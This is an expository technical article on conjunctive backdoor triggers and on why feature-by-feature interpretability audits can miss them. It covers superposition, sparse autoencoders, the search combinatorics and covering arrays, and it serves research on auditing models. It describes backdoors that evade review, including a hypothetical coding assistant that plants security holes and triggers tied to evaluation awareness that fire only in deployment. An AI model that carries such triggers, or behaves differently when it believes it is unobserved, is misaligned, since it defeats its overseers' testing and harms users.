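# Conjunctive triggers: harmful behaviour that depends on a rare combination of harmless features

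## Features, backdoors and the idea of checking a model feature by feature

A conjunctive trigger is a combination of individually harmless input properties that makes a neural network behave harmfully only when all of them are present. The topic belongs to both machine learning security, which includes the study of models that somebody has tampered with, and interpretability, where researchers try to work out what a network computes by looking at its internal numbers as well as its answers. Some interpretability researchers have hoped to show that a model is safe by listing everything it represents and checking each item. Conjunctive triggers are a problem for that plan because the harm need not appear under any single item.

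### Features and superposition

A neural network turns its input, such as text or an image, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. Each activation belongs to one neuron, so a layer with 512 neurons maps every input to a point in a 512-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in these numbers, such as a passage being in Korean or an image having a curved edge in one corner. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to give a satisfactory definition and worked with several. They usually picture each feature as having its own direction in the space of activations. The feature is strongly active when the activations extend far along that direction. If two features with directions $W_1$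 and $W_2$ are active at strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activations are the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives the list for "queen", as if gender and royalty were two directions that could be changed separately.

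Some features have a neuron to themselves, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so no single label would fit it.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Because they are not exactly at right angles, the features interfere, and when one is active, the others seem slightly active too.

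For example, suppose a network represents five features in only two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, even though those neighbours are absent. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero, which leaves the true feature at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel and have readings of only 0.19 each, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. After the same subtraction, only the absent feature has a reading above zero. Representing features this way therefore works well only if they seldom occur together.

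Elhage and colleagues tested this on very small networks that had to compress many artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, a network with five dimensions kept only the five most important of twenty features. As the features became sparser (active more rarely), the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and again used superposition once the features were sparse enough. These are toy models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

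### From activations to a feature dictionary

If the features are there but overlap, one can try to recover them after training. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out in a few lines. An encoder takes the activations $x$ and produces a much longer list of numbers $f(x)$, one for each candidate feature:

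$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the columns together are the feature dictionary. The rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of dictionary directions, with the entries of $f(x)$ as the weights. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

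$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is needed because there are infinitely many ways to write a short list of numbers as a sum drawn from a longer dictionary, and favouring sums with few terms narrows them down. He and colleagues used a newer variant that gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of active features directly. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries, aiming for 80 or 160 active entries at a time.

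That formula doesn't measure whether the resulting directions make sense to a person, so researchers have to check this afterwards. Bricken and colleagues took a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations, and obtained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They considered a feature good if a person can describe the inputs on which it is active, and if changing it affects the rest of the network in a way that fits that description. Single-feature inspection means judging a model by applying these two tests to each feature separately. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes an example of the second test, in which Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

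These dictionaries are probably far from complete. Amodei reports over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the list covered about 3 per cent at best. Larger dictionaries should help, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think they do. In its theory, a dictionary picks up features in order of how common they are in the training data, so a larger one keeps the smaller one's features and adds rarer ones. Dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two large embedding models, followed this pattern. For one type of layer, however, He and colleagues found that their larger dictionary restored the model's performance less reliably than the smaller one, perhaps because it broke stable features into fragments.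 Even if the theory holds everywhere, a safety reviewer could still miss the rarest features, because dictionaries pick them up last.

Late in 2026 several researchers questioned whether the dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition and that most neurons can be understood with better tools. From preliminary audits of one open language model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) have one main function. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in another open model, and its prediction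 error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron responds to a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains why it responds to two questions that seem unrelated. By their count, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

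This is good evidence that neurons are more readable than people thought in 2023, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Their 2.9 per cent is also an average over text, so a behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs would have almost no effect on it. The dispute probably matters less for conjunctive triggers than it seems to. If neurons are readable, a checker can list neurons instead of dictionary entries, which is easier, but three harmless neurons can still combine to do harm, just as three harmless dictionary entries can.

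### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour only on inputs that meet a particular condition, called the trigger.

Suppose a company buys a spam filter from a contractor. The filter sorts ordinary mail as well as its rivals do, but it lets through every message that contains the phrase "cobalt heron". The contractor's alteration is the backdoor and the phrase is the trigger. The company can test the filter on a hundred thousand real messages without detecting the backdoor, because none of them contains the phrase and the error rate is the same as for a filter without the backdoor. More testing of the same kind will not help much. The word "backdoor" normally implies that someone made the change on purpose, but a reviewer would face much the same problem if training had produced the behaviour by accident.

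Looking inside the filter seems to remove the need to guess the phrase. The filter's activations must differ when the phrase is present, or it could not treat those messages differently. If a feature dictionary has an entry for that difference, a reviewer who goes through the entries will find a feature that is active only on a strange pair of words and makes the filter pass obvious spam when turned up. Single-feature inspection therefore has an advantage over testing when the trigger consists of one feature and the dictionary contains it.

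### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the hope of listing all of a model's features, checking them, and concluding that the model lacks some harmful behaviour. Elhage and colleagues first argued for it because they wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and they saw no existing method that could show this. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains that ordinary evaluation falls short because machine learning usually measures average performance over some distribution of inputs. A claim that a model will never do something has to hold even in the worst case, including on inputs unlike any that the testers tried, such as those that trigger a backdoor.

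With a complete list of a network's features, one could make claims about every feature instead of only a sample. Logicians call the phrase "for every" a universal quantifier. Elhage and colleagues proposed that a complete list would provide one "over the fundamental units of neural network computation", and that this would be a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuits do not exist. A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out some computation. The researchers also thought a complete list might help with dangers nobody had thought to look for, since it would cover the network's behaviour "in a sense". Superposition makes the list hard to produce. Without superposition, listing the features would only mean listing the neurons.

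The paper presents the list of features as a promising tool and a step forward, but never as a proof of safety. A footnote adds that the obvious use of the list, showing that a model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, is not quite the goal, because any model that represents the world will also represent bad conduct. A model that can summarise a crime novel, for instance, presumably needs some feature for deceit. The hope is to establish a subtler claim, such as that no deceptive behaviour feature takes part in certain specified circuits. Olah returned to the idea eight months later and called it vague and highly speculative.

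*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a critical essay on the Alignment Forum, describes the strategy more bluntly as going through all the features and checking whether each is safe. This version leaves out circuits, and it is the one that a conjunctive trigger most clearly defeats. Whether the more careful version works is harder to determine and depends partly on results from cryptography.

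Two of the teams best known for pursuing complete decomposition also no longer make it their main focus. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe their team at Google DeepMind turning from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching and explaining misbehaviour in current models.

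A small hypothetical example shows the difficulty with checking a model feature by feature. A coding assistant has a complete and accurate feature dictionary, which includes one feature for Portuguese text, one for code that handles calendar dates, and one for mentions of a hospital. The assistant writes code with a concealed security hole when all three are active, but writes sound code when only one or two are.

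A reviewer checks the Portuguese entry. Its examples are news stories and recipes, and turning the feature up makes the assistant answer in Portuguese, so the entry passes. The calendar feature is active on booking systems and payroll scripts, and turning it up produces more talk of dates, so its entry passes too. The hospital entry's examples are appointment letters and medical dramas. The reviewer approves every entry, and each note in the file is correct. But the harm comes from how a later part of the network combines the three features, and the review did not cover that combination unless the dictionary happens to include an entry for it. Turning features up would have exposed the harm only if the reviewer had happened to turn up Portuguese while the assistant was writing date-handling code for a hospital.

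## What makes a trigger conjunctive

The coding assistant with the concealed security hole has a conjunctive trigger of order 3, because the trigger requires Portuguese text, calendar code and a hospital together.

### The definition

Let $a_i(x)$ be the strength of feature $f_i$ on input $x$, and let $t_i$ be the threshold above which that feature counts as active. Write $H(x) = 1$ if the model behaves harmfully on $x$. The features $f_1, \dots, f_k$ form a conjunctive trigger of order $k$ if

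$$H(x) = 1 \iff a_1(x) > t_1 \ \text{and}\ a_2(x) > t_2 \ \text{and}\ \dots\ \text{and}\ a_k(x) > t_k$$

$H$ refers to one particular behaviour, such as writing the security hole. The same assistant may still write bad code for other reasons.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes a backdoor by a function that returns 0 or 1 for each input. The model does its ordinary task when the function returns 0 and the attacker's task when it returns 1. A conjunctive trigger is the special case in which this function is an AND of several features. One of the paper's examples is a combination of words that can occur in an ordinary sentence, so nobody has to tamper with the input to activate the backdoor.

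The informal idea of a conjunctive trigger combines three separate conditions: each feature is harmless alone, every proper subset of the features is harmless, and the full combination is rare. The formula guarantees that proper subsets are harmless, which for $k \geq 2$ includes the single features. Single features can be harmless even when a larger proper subset is not. For example, if Portuguese and calendar code were enough to produce the security hole, each would still be harmless alone, but the trigger would have order 2 and the hospital would be irrelevant.

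Keeping every subset harmless seems to be the hard part in practice. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes a trigger that works only when all its keys appear together. It deals mainly with two-part triggers because, with too many parts, preventing every false activation becomes hard when only some of the keys are present.

The formula doesn't require the combination to be rare. If a hospital in Lisbon used the assistant for its booking system, all three features might occur together on the first morning. Rarity matters because a common trigger is easier to detect. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note, a model can't stay accurate on its main task unless the triggering inputs are a small part of the whole. But rarity depends on the set of inputs, and a combination that is very rare in a reviewer's test data can be routine for one customer.

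### What a reviewer would see

Suppose each feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the others. All $k$ are active on a fraction $p^k$. Given that $f_1$ is active, the chance of harm is therefore

$$P(\text{harm} \mid f_1 \text{ active}) = \frac{p^k}{p} = p^{\,k-1}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 3$, this is 1 in 10,000. With $k = 5$, it is 1 in 100 million.

A reviewer usually sees far fewer examples than that. For its safety-relevant features, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) shows representative texts from the 20 inputs that activate the feature most, along with experiments that turned the feature up or down. The table gives the chance that at least one of 20 such inputs contains the whole trigger, assuming a feature's strength is also independent of the other features.

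| Order $k$ | Harm per input | Harm when $f_1$ is active | Chance that 20 examples include the full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | certain | certain |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5 million |

Even a reviewer who happened to see the relevant example might notice nothing wrong, because the examples are input texts. This one would be a Portuguese document about hospital appointments and some date-handling code. Somebody would find the insecure code only by running the assistant on that input and reading the answer carefully.

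Ablation, which means switching a feature off and watching what changes, doesn't do much better. Among a million ordinary inputs, the Portuguese feature is active on about 10,000. Switching it off makes many of the answers to these less Portuguese, as expected, and removes a security hole from about one. Turning the feature up on all million inputs produces more harmful answers, about 100, because the other two features are already active together on that many inputs. That is still only 1 in 10,000, and for a trigger of order 5 the same experiment would produce an expected 0.01 harmful answers.

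A reviewer also cannot rely on picking out the most suspicious features and combining them. *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) gives a harmless illustration, using a database of animals to explain why a classifier would call a tortoise a reptile. No single feature is enough, since 79 per cent of the non-reptiles also lack feathers and 55 per cent lack hair. No pair is enough either, but some triples are. For example, no non-reptile in the database is non-aquatic, toothless and four-legged. The three features that individually best separate reptiles from other animals are having four legs, having no teeth and being the size of a cat, but many non-reptiles also have all three.

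### Triggers that resemble a conjunction

A single rare token (a word or piece of a word) is a trigger of order 1. However rare the token is, the harmful behaviour occurs whenever the token's feature is active, so the feature's top examples all come from triggering inputs.

A model can also have several triggers joined by OR, meaning that any one of them is enough. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) separates such triggers from composite ones, which need every key, and notes that incomplete combinations of a composite trigger can appear benign. In an OR, every feature is harmful alone, so inspecting features one at a time has as many chances to succeed as there are triggers. However, OR triggers cause problems for detection methods that look for one shortcut to one answer. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) defines the triggering examples as the union of one set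 per trigger, and reports that up to ten triggers could coexist in an image classifier. For this reason, none of the four detection methods it tested could accurately identify the target of the attack.

The differences are easy to see with three independent features, each active on 1 input in 100.

| Harm occurs when | Chance of harm when $f_1$ is active |
|---|---|
| $f_1$ is active | 100% |
| at least one of the three is active (OR) | 100% |
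| an odd number of the three are active (XOR) | 98% |
| at least two of the three are active (threshold) | 2% |
| all three are active (AND) | 0.01% |

A threshold trigger adds up the features' strengths, usually with weights, and fires when the total is high enough. If features could only be on or off, an AND of three would be a sum with its threshold between 2 and 3. But real features vary in strength. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and each feature normally has strength 1. All three are then necessary on ordinary inputs, but a reviewer who turns one of them up to 3 will set off the trigger with that feature alone. A strict AND would still require the other two, however strong the first feature was.

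Parity, or XOR, is one of the easiest triggers in the table to catch because these features are rare. When one is active, the other two are usually absent, so the count is odd and harm follows. Parity is the standard example of a function that can't be predicted from only some of its inputs, but it is hard to catch only when each feature is active about half the time.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measure how much a model's response depends on interactions between features. They keep or remove random subsets of features, record the response, and find the best prediction that only adds up single-feature effects. The additivity residual is the share of the variance that this prediction leaves unexplained. They prove that it equals the share due to interactions when the features are kept independently. For the parity of three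 features, each present half the time, the residual is 100 per cent, and adding terms for pairs doesn't reduce it. For an AND of three features at the same odds, it is about 57 per cent. But if each feature is present only 1 time in 100, single-feature effects explain just 0.03 per cent of the variance in the AND, pairs explain 2.9 per cent, and the three-way interaction explains the remaining 97 per cent. Single-feature measurements therefore miss an AND of rare features almost as completely as they miss parity at even odds.

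In real language models, Ma and colleagues found a residual above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that they tested, though many were small. The small residuals are less reassuring than they seem, because most of the experiments used only the 16 strongest features already active on a prompt and so could not reveal a trigger whose features had never come together on one of those prompts. In a separate test, the researchers added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B, an open model, while it answered exam questions. The single-feature prediction left about 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39 per cent.

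Copying internal values between two runs of a model also helps distinguish an AND from an OR. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a small example with one run that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. If the behaviour needs both A and B, copying A alone into the inactive run has no effect, because B is still missing, while spoiling either one in the active run stops the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, copying one into the inactive run produces the behaviour, and spoiling only one in the active run doesn't stop it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to show that spoiling components recovers complete AND gates, restoring them recovers complete OR gates, and either method recovers components whose effects merely add up.

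A reviewer who already has an input that activates a conjunctive trigger can find the features responsible by removing them one at a time. A reviewer with only ordinary inputs has to add features, and adding them one at a time fails for an AND. An AND gate isn't suspicious in itself, because Chen and colleagues found that AND gates in language models often connect paths for different functions that a task needs.

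An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that somebody has calculated to make a model fail. A Portuguese hospital's booking system can set off a conjunctive trigger without any such calculation. The perturbation also need not correspond to any features that a person could name. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that universal perturbations, which work across many inputs, succeed against unmodified models, whereas backdoors require a modified model.

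Overlapping directions can accidentally produce something closer to a conjunction. In the example of five features stored in two dimensions, two active features could produce a false reading for the absent feature between them. If that absent feature causes harm, two harmless features have caused it together. However, the reading is a sum, so either of the two alone at double strength would produce the same reading. The harmful feature is also on the list, so turning it up would expose it. Some apparent interactions may come from the dictionary instead of the model, since *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) reports that the separability of dictionary features depends on design choices that may seem incidental.

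### What "harmless alone" means

"Alone" has to mean "without the rest of the trigger", because a typical input activates dozens of features. "Harmless" has to describe what the model then does, because a feature's label is a poor guide. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a feature associated with code execution that was active at a strength of 150 to 180 both when a model wrote a security vulnerability directly and when the text was framed as a warning. In safe text its strength was below 20. A reviewer couldn't classify this feature as safe or dangerous without knowing what accompanied it. The paper goes too far, however, in concluding that warning about a vulnerability and implementing one are the same operation for the model, because other features could still differ.

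A harder case is a feature meaning "this is deployment, not a test", which is an ordinary thing for a model to represent. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a direction in the activations of six open models to separate real user prompts from benchmark questions. At the best layer, it correctly ranked a random pair of one user prompt and one benchmark question more than 70 per cent of the time in every model, where guessing would give 50. The distinction was already present in the two base models they tested, which had not been trained as assistants. The direction may partly track the style of benchmark questions, but a trigger could exploit a difference in style just as well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a similar signal across 35 open models.

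A reviewer could hardly reject a model for having a feature that distinguishes tests from deployment. But a trigger that requires this feature to indicate deployment, unlike one that requires the Portuguese feature, can't fire in any test the model recognises. Suppose a model could tell tests from deployment perfectly, and its trigger combined deployment with two independent features that are each active on 1 input in 100. The harm would occur on 1 in 10,000 inputs in real use and never in testing, however many tests the reviewer ran. The feature is harmless alone by the formal definition, but when it is part of a trigger, the trigger's rarity in testing is no evidence of its rarity in use.

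In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in automated audits, against roughly 0.3 per cent in a sample of internal use. When its researchers suppressed the directions related to this awareness in an early version of the model, misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Cooperation with misuse changed most, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This suggests that a model's sense of being tested can affect how it behaves, but it isn't evidence of a conjunctive trigger.

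Testers may also find it hard to tell whether the feature was active during a particular test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put a marker in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of interpretability methods they tried on the model's activations could reliably predict the marker.

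Features that are correlated in practice change the arithmetic. Without independence, the chance of harm for a trigger of order 3 is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid f_1) = P(f_2 \mid f_1)\, P(f_3 \mid f_1, f_2)$$

If both factors are 0.1 instead of 0.01, the chance is 1 in 100, and a reviewer with 20 examples has an 18 per cent chance of meeting the full trigger. If the three features always occur together, the chance is 1, and the trigger is as visible as one of order 1. If they never occur together in ordinary text, the chance is 0, and only a deliberately constructed input will set the trigger off. A reviewer therefore can't judge how well a combination is hidden from how common each feature is alone. The order can also be unclear. If all the Portuguese date-handling code in the data came from hospitals, watching the model wouldn't be enough to distinguish a trigger of order 2 from one of order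 3, and someone would have to switch the hospital feature off to find out.

Correlation can also distort the feature list. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder that recovered four artificial features perfectly when they occurred independently, but partly merged two of them when one occurred only alongside the other. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a related failure in an artificial setting. An autoencoder limited to an average of 1.8 active entries, when the correct average was 2, mixed correlated features into one another's entries. A reviewer who examines one such entry is examining parts of several features.

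Some combinations are openly dangerous although their parts are not. A request might involve a particular woman's address, the hours when she is home alone, and ways to approach a house unnoticed. A courier, a carer and a birdwatcher could each have a good reason to ask about one of these, but together they suggest stalking. An assistant that answers all such questions satisfies the formula without anyone having tampered with it, because its help becomes harmful only when the three coincide. It goes wrong by carrying on as before when the last feature changes what the right response is. With a backdoor, as in the Portuguese hospital example, the assistant's behaviour changes even though the right response stays the same. Anyone who reads the whole request can recognise the stalker's plan without looking inside the model, but a hospital's appointment dates would not warn them of a security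 hole.

The network may also have a feature, $g$, that is active exactly when Portuguese, calendar code and a hospital are all present. Harm is certain whenever $g$ is active. The trigger has order 3 in terms of the original features and order 1 in terms of $g$, so the order is relative to a list of features. Likewise, the spam filter's "cobalt heron" has order 2 if the list contains only single words and order 1 if the phrase has its own entry. The order that matters for single-feature inspection is the one relative to the reviewer's list.

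Whether $g$ exists depends on where and how the network computes the AND. Even if $g$ exists and has an entry in the dictionary, the reviewer may struggle to see which features it combines. According to *PolySAE* (2026), ordinary sparse autoencoders cannot represent both basic features and their non-linear combinations. For example, "administrators" can have its own entry, but the dictionary cannot show that it combines a stem with a suffix.

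The entry may also be missing because the combination is so rare. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center warns that if catastrophic inputs are rare, an autoencoder's training data is unlikely to contain any. How rare they must be depends on the amount of data. If a combination of three features appeared in one sample per million, the 8 billion samples that Bricken and colleagues used would contain about 8,000 examples, which might be enough for the autoencoder to learn an entry. For a combination of five features with the same individual rates, the expected number of examples is 0.8.

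## How many combinations there are, and how to search without trying them all

If a dictionary has no entry for the whole combination, a reviewer has to search combinations of the entries it does have. There are far too many to try one by one, but the reviewer may not need to try them all.

### The counting argument

The argument against searching assumes that any set of $k$ features could be the trigger, and that the only way to check a set is to activate it in its own test. A model with $m$ features has $\binom{m}{k}$ such sets, so the search would take up to $\binom{m}{k}$ tests, which is close to $m^k/k!$ for small $k$. With a million features, the numbers are as follows.

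| Order $k$ | Sets of $k$ features | Time at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5 years |
| 5 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 260 billion years |

Nobody can run a large language model a billion times per second, so the real times would be much longer. A longer feature list would also add to them. The 30 million features that Amodei reports form about 4.5 × 10²¹ triples, 27,000 times as many as a million features do.

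Searching for a trigger phrase instead of a set of features leads to similar numbers. If a model's vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the phrase has at most $S_{\max}$ of them, then the number of possible phrases, as *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, is

$$\sum_{S=1}^{S_{\max}} V^S$$

With 50,000 tokens and phrases of up to five, this is about 3 × 10²³.

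Treating every possible set of features as a potential trigger is a sensible worst case, but a reviewer may know something that narrows the search. If she correctly guesses that one of a trigger's three features is for being in deployment, she only has to search pairs of features to find the other two. She could also search a shortlist of suspicious features. A shortlist of 1,000 has only 166 million triples, but the search fails if the list omits any of the trigger's features, and few people would include calendar dates.

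The weakest premise is that each set needs its own test.

### Covering many combinations with one test

An input with 100 active features tests all 161,700 triples of those features at once. Inputs with more active features test more triples.

Suppose the reviewer can switch features on at will. In each test she switches on each of the $m$ features with probability $q$, independently of the others. A particular set of $k$ features is then fully on with probability $q^k$. The chance that $N$ independent tests all miss it is

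$$(1-q^k)^N \le e^{-Nq^k}$$

The expected number of sets that no test has covered is therefore at most $\binom{m}{k}e^{-Nq^k}$. This falls to 1 when

$$N = \frac{\ln \binom{m}{k}}{q^k}$$

A million features form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples ($k=3$), and the natural logarithm of that number is about 39.7. With $q = 1/2$, the reviewer needs about 320 tests to cover the triples. Another 37 tests reduce the chance of missing even one triple to below 1 per cent.

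So few tests are enough because each one covers about an eighth of all triples. A particular trigger would come up after eight tests on average, and the other 300 or so are needed to cover every triple. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 1,000 features to a million roughly doubles it.

Once a test produces the harm, finding the features responsible takes about 19 more tests per feature, or around 60 for a trigger of order 3. The reviewer can list the half a million active features and repeatedly halve the range in which a trigger feature must lie, checking each time whether the harm persists.

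The derivation assumes that the reviewer switches the features on independently. Ordinary text doesn't satisfy this assumption, because the features in some triples never occur together. Different triples don't have to be independent of one another, because expected numbers add up either way. The derivation also assumes that the extra active features don't disturb the trigger, and that the reviewer recognises the harm when it occurs.

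Switching on half of all features at once would certainly make them interfere with one another. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and represents a million features in random directions, each with strength 1 when active. Two such directions typically overlap by about 1/64, positively or negatively. On an ordinary input with 100 active features, these overlaps add up to a false reading of about 0.16 on each other feature, which is small beside a true reading of 1. With 500,000 active features, the false reading is about 11. Active and inactive features would then look almost the same, and a neuron that normally responds to three particular features would fire or stay silent more or less at random. The activations would also be about 70 times as long as usual, unlike anything a real input produces.

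A combination of features can be unrealistic even when the number of features is realistic. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from dictionary features for a small language model. They moved real activations step by step towards a target and recorded when the model's final layer changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 41 when the target was another real activation and at step 52 when it was random. For artificial targets, it happened at step 50 if their features matched those of a real activation in number, strength and rarity, and at step 43 if the angles between the features were also realistic. But even the artificial activations with realistic angles were less robust to small disturbances than real ones. A reviewer who switches on arbitrary features and sees no harmful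 behaviour therefore can't be sure that a real input with the same features would be harmless.

If each test instead has a realistic number of active features, most of the saving disappears. The table gives the number of random tests needed to cover every combination of a million features.

| Features active at once | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 ($q = 1/2$) | 110 | 320 | 2,100 |
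| 10,000 ($q = 10^{-2}$) | 270,000 | 4 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 ($q = 10^{-4}$) | 3 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ |

With 100 features active in each test, covering all triples takes about 5,000 times as many tests as the 8 billion samples on which Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries. Choosing the tests more cleverly can't help much, because each test covers only 161,700 triples, so any design needs at least 10¹² tests.

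The middle row may be attainable for some triggers. If a trigger can combine features from anywhere in a long document, a reviewer could write prompts that each cover many subjects and activate thousands of features. Forty million tests would be expensive but possible. Order 5 would take 600 billion tests, which is still too many for most reviewers.

### Covering arrays and faults in ordinary software

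Software testers have long used the same method, and it works well for them. Suppose a device has ten on-off switches, and any three might interact to make it fail. Trying every setting takes 1,024 tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains a set of 13 tests that covers all eight on-off combinations for every group of three switches.

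Such a set of tests is a covering array. It is a table with one row for each test and one column for each factor, such as a switch. For any $k$ columns, every possible combination of their values appears in at least one row. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, show that if each of $m$ factors has $v$ possible values, an array exists with roughly

$$v^k \ln\binom{m}{k} + v^k$$

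rows. Their method begins with random rows, as in the derivation above, and then adds one row for each combination that the random rows missed. For 54 factors with three values each, there are 18.8 billion six-way combinations. The method covers them all in at most 13,162 tests, of which 12,402 are random. NIST has produced test sets for systems with more than 2,000 parameters.

The arrays are efficient because every parameter in an ordinary program has some value in every test, and the tester can usually choose that value freely. Nearly all features in a neural network are off at any moment, and the reviewer can't turn half of them on without breaking the model.

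Testers using a covering array also have to choose $k$. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. They counted how many conditions had to hold together to trigger each failure. Their figures, and later ones for network security from the 2010 guide, show the percentage of failures triggered by a given number of conditions or fewer.

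| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

No failure in these studies needed more than six conditions, and NIST's *Our Research Program* reports the same maximum, with at most rare exceptions, across thousands of failure reports. If no fault in a program needs more than six conditions, testing all six-way combinations is as good as testing everything, at least for parameters with few possible values. But nobody can know a new program's maximum in advance, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

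The data also have gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions may never occur, or may occur once and be impossible to reproduce, so it would be missing from the reports. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that bugs with especially complex causes tend to involve more interacting factors. Programmers do sometimes write conditions with many variables. Of 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 19 had seven or more variables, including one with 19 variables, according to the 2010 guide.

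Accidental conjunctive triggers might follow a similar pattern, with most depending on two or three features, though nobody has collected comparable data for neural networks. The pattern is much less useful for predicting deliberate backdoors, because nearly all the faults in the NIST studies were mistakes, and an attacker who knows that reviewers stop at six features has a reason to use seven.

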